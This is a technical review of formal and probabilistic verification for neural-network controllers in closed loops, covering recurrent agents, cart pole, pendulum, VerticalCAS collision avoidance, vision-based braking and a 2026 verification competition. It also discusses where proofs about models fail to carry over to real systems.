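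Still, the number never exceeds 1. The interval from 0 to 1 contains the starting value, and halving a number in this interval gives another number in it. The interval is therefore an *inductive invariant*, a set of states that contains all initial states and that the system can never leave. If every state in such a set is safe, the system is always safe, but finding such a set is difficult.

Hosseini and Lomuscio compute every action that the agent could ever take while its observations come from safe states, and check that none of these actions leads from a safe state to an unsafe one. This check can fail for a safe agent, because it combines each state with actions that the agent would choose only in other states.

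Hosseini and colleagues use two searches. The first works outwards from the initial states until it reaches a fixed point, as in 2018, but includes the agent's memory. The second starts with every possible combination of state and memory and computes which combinations can occur after one step, two steps and so on. This set never grows. Once all the states left in it are safe, every run is safe from that step onwards, and only the earlier steps need a direct check.

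Suppose the halving number could in principle be anything from 0 to 8. From anywhere in that range, it is at most 4 after one step, at most 2 after two and at most 1 after three. Before the third step, the actual run passes through 1, ½ and ¼, all within the limit. The inward search therefore proves in three steps that the number always stays within the limit, which the outward search could never prove.

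Refuting "eventually at the goal" requires a run that never gets there. One way to find one is to look for a *lasso*, a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. If the environment's state and the agent's memory are both the same as before, the run can repeat the loop forever. The memory has to match because the agent might otherwise act differently the second time.

The published algorithm for this search can report a lasso where none exists. It compares the states reachable at one step with those reachable at an earlier step, and reports a lasso if the two sets overlap. But the overlap may come from two different runs. For example, suppose a counter starts at 4 or 5 and goes down by one until it reaches 0. After one step it is at 3 or 4. Because 4 is in both sets, the algorithm would report that the counter may never reach 0, although it always does. The definition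 in the paper's text is correct, because it requires a single run to revisit a state. The chained program can express this with one more constraint, which makes the variables of the two steps equal.

An inductive invariant can also refute an "eventually" property if it contains no goal states. This shows that no run reaches the goal, whereas a lasso shows only that some run doesn't. The table lists what each method can do when it succeeds.

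| Method | "Always" | "Eventually" |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the first k steps | can refute | can prove |
| Lasso search | – | can refute |
| Inductive invariant | can prove | can refute |

Even together, these methods cannot settle some simple questions. In the halving example, the number never reaches 0, but it also never repeats a value, so there is no lasso. The outward search never finishes, and the sets in the inward search always contain 0, so the answer is "unknown" however long the searches run.

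### Cart pole, pendulum and several agents

Hosseini and colleagues tested "always" on the cart pole. The agent receives the cart's position and the pole's angle and pushes the cart left or right. The cart starts at the centre with the pole upright. The property is that the angle never exceeds ε and the cart never moves more than 1 from the centre. They tested four values of ε from π/40 to π/10 and limited each search to nine steps.

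For a single recurrent layer of 16 units, the tool refuted the property for every ε in under three seconds. For two layers of 16 units, it proved the property for every ε in 5 to 12 seconds. For a single layer of 32 units, it proved the property for ε = π/40 in 41 seconds, ran out of time for π/30 and π/10, and found no invariant for π/20 after more than two hours.

The results for the 32-unit network are hard to reconcile. A pole that never leans beyond π/40 never leans beyond π/30 or π/10 either, so the proof for π/40 should also cover the other two cases. The search should also have found proofs for those cases, because the fixed point used in the π/40 proof doesn't depend on ε.

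For three of the four values of ε, the proofs for the two-layer network come from an inward search that ended after one step. But Hosseini and colleagues give the cart's range as −4.8 to 4.8, and no push can move a cart from the end of that range to within 1 of the centre in a single step. Either the search started from a smaller set than the algorithm specifies, or the table contains a mistake. The formula also bounds the angle on only one side, as in the 2018 pendulum study.

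The pendulum served as the test for "eventually". The agent sees only the position of the pendulum's free end, and its goal is to raise that end to a height of at least 1 − ε, where 1 is fully upright. With ε = 0.15, the pendulum may be up to 32 degrees from upright, and with ε = 0.01 up to 8 degrees. The pendulum only has to reach this zone once. Of three networks, the smallest, with ten recurrent units, performed worst. For the network with two layers of ten units, three of the four searches ran out of time at a depth of 20 steps. The pendulum starts from a range of positions, so if the code follows the published lasso algorithm, some of the refutations may be false.

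In the last experiment, two or four agents should spread out over the same number of landmarks without colliding. Hosseini and colleagues checked two nested properties of the first agent, that it reaches a landmark and stays there and that it keeps coming back to one, both with time limits of up to nine steps. They report that one property holds and the other fails, but their formulas appear in the opposite order from their descriptions. According to the formulas, the agent reaches a landmark and stays but doesn't keep coming back, which is impossible because an agent that stays at a landmark is there at every later step. The descriptions must therefore be in the right order, so the agent keeps coming back but doesn't stay. Solving time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

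### Estimates instead of proofs

In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) argue that exact worst-case verification is the wrong goal for recurrent agents, because it takes too much computation and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't show how often an agent fails. They say the computation needed for the 2019 unrolling grows exponentially with the number of steps. According to the published counts, the size of the program grows only with the cube of the number of steps, but the time to solve it can grow exponentially in the worst case.

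Their alternative estimates, for one fixed observation, what share of the agent's possible memories would lead to a bad action. They run the trained agent to collect memories that really occur, train a classifier to recognise such memories, and then estimate the share by sampling, with a chosen margin of error and level of confidence. For a team of agents, the result is that of the worst agent. However, the method covers only a single action, so it doesn't show whether the closed loop ever reaches a bad state. Even when the estimated share is small, there may be rare failures that an exact search would find.

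Marzari and Marchesini also object that methods based on intervals include memories that no sequence of observations could produce, and so raise false alarms. This is true of bound propagation, and the inward search for invariants also starts from such memories. The objection doesn't apply to the chained program, because every memory in it comes from a run that starts in an allowed initial state.

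## What a proof about the model says about the real system

A proof about an agent-environment system covers every run of the model, but an engineer wants to know about the physical system, such as a pendulum or an aircraft. In the journal version of their study of non-deterministic environments, Akintunde and colleagues, including Lomuscio, write that neural components in safety-critical systems need verification before deployment. They consider it an advantage of exact methods that they produce no false positives or false negatives. They present their own method more modestly, as a way to find "shallow bugs", faults that appear within a few steps of the start.

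The claim about false positives and negatives is correct for the model. Both can still occur in the real system, and their likelihood depends on what the model replaces or leaves out.

### A network in place of the physics

The pendulum's equations contain a sine, which is not piecewise linear. In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues trained networks to approximate the sine and cosine functions and verified the pendulum with those networks in their place. They leave the choice of error measure open, giving the average error over a representative sample as an example. They point out that a network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, but this only means that a good enough network exists. The trained network may still be inaccurate in some places even if its average error is small.

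The counterexample trace from the pendulum study shows such an error. The paper does not compare the trace with the equations, but it prints enough numbers to do so. According to the equations, an angle θ, a velocity v and a torque a lead to the velocity v + 0.05 × (15 sin θ + 3a) after one step. The trace starts at θ = 0.049 and v = 0.115 with a torque of −1.54, which gives

0.115 + 0.05 × (0.735 − 4.62) ≈ −0.079.

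The tool reports −0.075. Rounding in the printed digits could explain about 0.002, or half of the gap. In the second step, the equations give −0.181 from the tool's intermediate state, and the tool reports −0.176. A sine network whose output is about 0.006 too high would account for both differences. That error is small relative to the function's range of −1 to 1, but it is about an eighth of the correct value at this angle.

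Applying the equations to both steps with the same torques gives a final velocity of −0.185, so the gap doubles to 0.009. The final angle is 0.036 instead of 0.037, still above the limit of 0.031, so this violation does not depend on the approximation. A proof with a margin of 0.001 would be less secure. Akintunde and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of the approximation grows with the number of steps and that longer runs need a finer approximation. Near upright, with the torque unchanged, a small error grows by a factor of about 1.2 per step, or almost fivefold over eight steps, although a good controller counteracts this.

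The encoding could allow for the network's error. If the network is never more than ε away from the true function, the program can let the next state lie anywhere within the resulting margin instead of fixing it exactly. The constraints stay linear, and every run of the original equations satisfies them. If the program had no solution, that would be a proof about the original equations, but a solution might be a false alarm. Such a worst-case ε is not hard to find for a sine on a bounded interval.

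The tools in the yearly competition for closed-loop verification enclose the true equations in a similar way, which makes their results less precise. One task in 2026 was to show that a small four-rotor drone reaches a target altitude and stays near it. Sasaki and colleagues report that simulations suggested the controller was correct, but JuliaReach could prove this only for a set of starting states 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions. CORA proved it for the full set in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach first had to divide the set into 1,024 parts and took almost an hour.

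The equations may also describe the machine inaccurately. The competition's pendulum, for example, has no friction. One remedy is to prove the property for every disturbance up to a stated size. Julian and Kochenderfer did this for a simulated car that is too weak to drive straight up a hill and must rock back and forth to gain speed. They proved that the car always reaches the top if the disturbance stays within a quarter of the engine's full force. In simulations where the disturbance always opposed the engine, the car reached the top whenever the disturbance was below half of full force, so over-approximation may have made the proven limit as low as half the real one. Random disturbances did not change the simulated results, so testing with them alone would not have shown that a disturbance can keep the car from reaching the top.

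### Between the steps

These models also advance in discrete time steps, and the property checked for VerticalCAS, the collision-avoidance system, covers the altitude difference only at whole seconds. In the trace that starts with a descent of 22.5 ft/s, the aircraft are 100.1 feet apart after two steps, which counts as safe. By the same equations of motion, they are less than 100 feet apart about 0.02 seconds later. The check at the third step catches this violation, but the checks could miss a shorter one that begins and ends between whole seconds. The altitude at any fixed moment within a step is a linear function of the climb rate and the acceleration, so the same encoding could include extra checks at such moments.

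A proof also depends on the controller's timing. In the competition's pendulum problem, the network updates its torque every 0.05 seconds, and the pendulum must be within one radian of upright from half a second onwards. Three tools proved that it meets this requirement. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that reacts continuously. Sasaki and colleagues report that, under that assumption, one run is still outside the safe range after half a second. The proof therefore holds for this network at this update rate, and even a faster rate would need a new proof.

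### Three accelerations for a whole range

After an advisory such as "do not descend" or CL1500, a VerticalCAS pilot who is not yet complying may choose any acceleration between g/4 and g/3, but Akintunde and colleagues check only the two ends and the midpoint of this range. While the sequence of advisories stays the same and the pilot has not yet reached the required climb rate, the altitude difference is a linear function of the accelerations, so the checks cover its extreme values, which occur at the ends of the range. A value in between can still matter if it leads to a state in which the network gives a different advisory, and the study does not rule this out.

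For safety properties, the acceleration could be a real variable between g/4 and g/3 instead of being limited to the three values, and the encoding would still be a MILP. This works because a violation requires only one bad choice at each step. Only properties such as "some good path exists" need a fixed number of next states.

Julian and Kochenderfer use a different method to cover the whole range. They divide the possible situations into 3.65 million cells and use a verifier to find which advisories the network could give somewhere in each cell. This took 32.8 million queries and 175 hours of processor time. They then compute, second by second, which cells the aircraft could reach with any permitted acceleration. The result is an over-approximation, because the method treats every advisory possible somewhere in a cell as possible everywhere in it.

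Julian and Kochenderfer's safety proof fails if the pilot may accelerate at up to g/2, because the reachable set then overlaps the collision zone. It also fails with a pilot delay of up to three seconds, because the pilot may be following outdated advice. For example, the pilot's aircraft may be slightly below the other one and still climbing when the system advises a descent. The aircraft ends up above the other, so the system reverses its advice, but the pilot now starts to follow the old advice to descend. This can repeat until the aircraft meet. Julian and Kochenderfer restored the guarantee by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once.

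Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, object that both of these aircraft studies need strong assumptions about how the aircraft move. Under weaker assumptions, some sequence of accelerations will probably lead to a collision, and a yes-or-no method will classify the system as unsafe however unlikely that sequence is. They therefore give each acceleration a probability and compute an upper limit on the probability of a near collision. In their model, the pilot responds to each advisory one second late and accelerates in the wrong direction 20% of the time. The other aircraft may climb or descend.

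| Study | Pilot | Other aircraft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | three accelerations, no delay | level flight | more than 100 feet apart at each of ten steps, from the slowest descent |
| Julian and Kochenderfer | any acceleration in the range, no delay | level flight | no near collision |
| Katz and colleagues | three accelerations with probabilities, one second late | three accelerations with equal probabilities | probability of a near collision below 0.0605 |

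The limit of 0.0605 applies to every starting situation 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation. In the worst situation, both aircraft are descending fast, with the other aircraft about 660 feet below. When both start in level flight, the limit is 0.0473. The full analysis took about ten days on nine processor cores, and Katz and colleagues expect that more computation would lower the limit. The limit is proven for their model, unlike an estimate from samples.

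The model uses deliberately pessimistic assumptions about pilots, so the six per cent risk is not a forecast for real flights. The model also still leaves out possible choices, with only three accelerations, because the method requires a finite number of outcomes. The guarantee now depends on the probabilities as well.

### Rounding in the solver

The proofs about MILPs assume exact arithmetic, but solvers round. Akintunde and colleagues note that Gurobi, the solver used with VenMAS, allows constraint violations of up to 10⁻⁶ by default.

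An error of that size can grow inside the encoding. If a ReLU unit has the very loose limits l = −200 and u = 300, and the solver accepts δ = 0.000001 as zero, the constraint y ≤ uδ allows an output of 0.0003 when the unit should be inactive, and later layers may amplify it. Tight limits improve reliability as well as speed, since with u = 3 the output could be at most 0.000003.

In 2018, Akintunde and colleagues wrote that rounding could in theory produce invalid results but that they had seen no such problems. If the solver returns a run that doesn't exist, an engineer can detect the mistake by running the network and the environment from the same initial state. A false report that there is no solution would be hard to notice, because it gives the engineer no run to replay.

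Julian and Kochenderfer got some wrong answers when they ran two verifiers, Reluplex and ReluVal, on the hill-climbing car. Across about 340,000 cells, Reluplex found three more possible actions than ReluVal. The extra actions came from points just outside the cells, which Reluplex had accepted because of its tolerance, and they disappeared with a smaller tolerance. These false alarms could have weakened a proof but not made it wrong.

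Proving slightly more than necessary, such as a separation of 101 feet instead of 100, leaves a margin for small errors. This margin isn't always enough, because a tiny error can change which advisory the pilot receives when two have almost the same score, and the aircraft may then move quite differently.

### Cameras

The agents in Lomuscio's case studies read a few numbers, such as an angle or a climb rate, and the model assumes that these are correct. Many real agents must estimate them from camera images. The journal version by Akintunde and colleagues cites 2018 work by Panagiotis Kouvaros and Lomuscio on image-processing networks, but lists it among methods for networks studied without an environment. Few closed-loop studies cover agents that take camera images directly as input, according to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on networks that locate points in images.

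To close the loop, the model needs a rule that turns each state into an image. No formula exists for this, so researchers train a second network to generate the images. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that this second network adds error at every step. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives guarantees that are partly probabilistic, and even so its controllers only handle grayscale images of fairly low resolution.

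The most detailed recent results concern a car that must brake before it hits an obstacle. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) divide the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. The car receives a 32 × 32 pixel image 20 times per second. One network uses the image to estimate the distance to the obstacle, and another, with 700 hidden units, sets how hard the car brakes.

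For grayscale images and an existing image generator, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. An earlier method had left 38% of the cells undecided. Most of the failures are unavoidable. With the braking constants given in the paper, a car at 30 m/s needs at least 57 metres to stop, and no controller could stop in time from nearly a third of the starting situations.

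The analysis took 1,043 hours on a graphics processor. Akinwande and colleagues trained their own generator for colour images, with adjustable inputs for conditions such as lighting. After 550 hours, they had settled over 80% of the cells. They had to replace the network that estimates the distance, because the original type is much harder to verify. In a separate test with a ten-hour limit, they verified 120 cells with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original type and size. But the original type was more accurate, with an average error of 0.17 metres, compared with 0.38 metres for the replacement.

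These guarantees hold for the generated images. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely their generator matches sample images from a driving simulator, and they acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects it to a real camera. The gap is the same as with the pendulum's sine network, which can be compared with the true function at every angle, but it is harder to close because there is no such function for a camera.

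### How large a system the tools can handle

The networks in Lomuscio's case studies mostly have between ten and about a hundred hidden units, and those in the 2026 competition are not much larger. Sasaki and colleagues put the maximum at a thousand units and five hidden layers, with at most 12 inputs, and note that tools for standalone networks can handle larger ones. The braking controller shows that closed-loop verification can also handle larger networks, given enough computing time.

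The competition's tools can handle more time steps than the exact methods, which rarely get past ten. The drone problem, for example, has 50. But progress is slow. The organisers used the same 12 problems in 2025 and 2026, and the returning tools solved essentially the same ones both years. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem whose speed limit depends non-linearly on distance. CORA could solve a cart-pole problem with a control step every 0.02 seconds only after shrinking the range of each starting variable to 40% of its original size.

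A simplified version of VerticalCAS is still one of the 12 problems. The tools that attempt it assume the pilot follows a single rule, always choosing either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together. CORA and CROWN-Reach ran both versions, each in less than half a second. For an initial descent of 22.5 ft/s, they found the system safe with the middle acceleration and unsafe with the worst one, which agrees with the trace from VenMAS. For 19.5 ft/s, they proved it safe in both versions, which makes it more likely that the contrary result from the tool NNV in 2020 was a false alarm.

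The simplified test is still weaker than the original, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest in the next second is not necessarily the worst choice overall. A different one might lead to a worse advisory later. VenMAS checks every combination of the three accelerations. Agreement between the tools also doesn't show whether the networks receive the climb rate in the right unit. The 2026 problem description still gives the advisories in feet per second, so tools that follow it could all make the same mistake.
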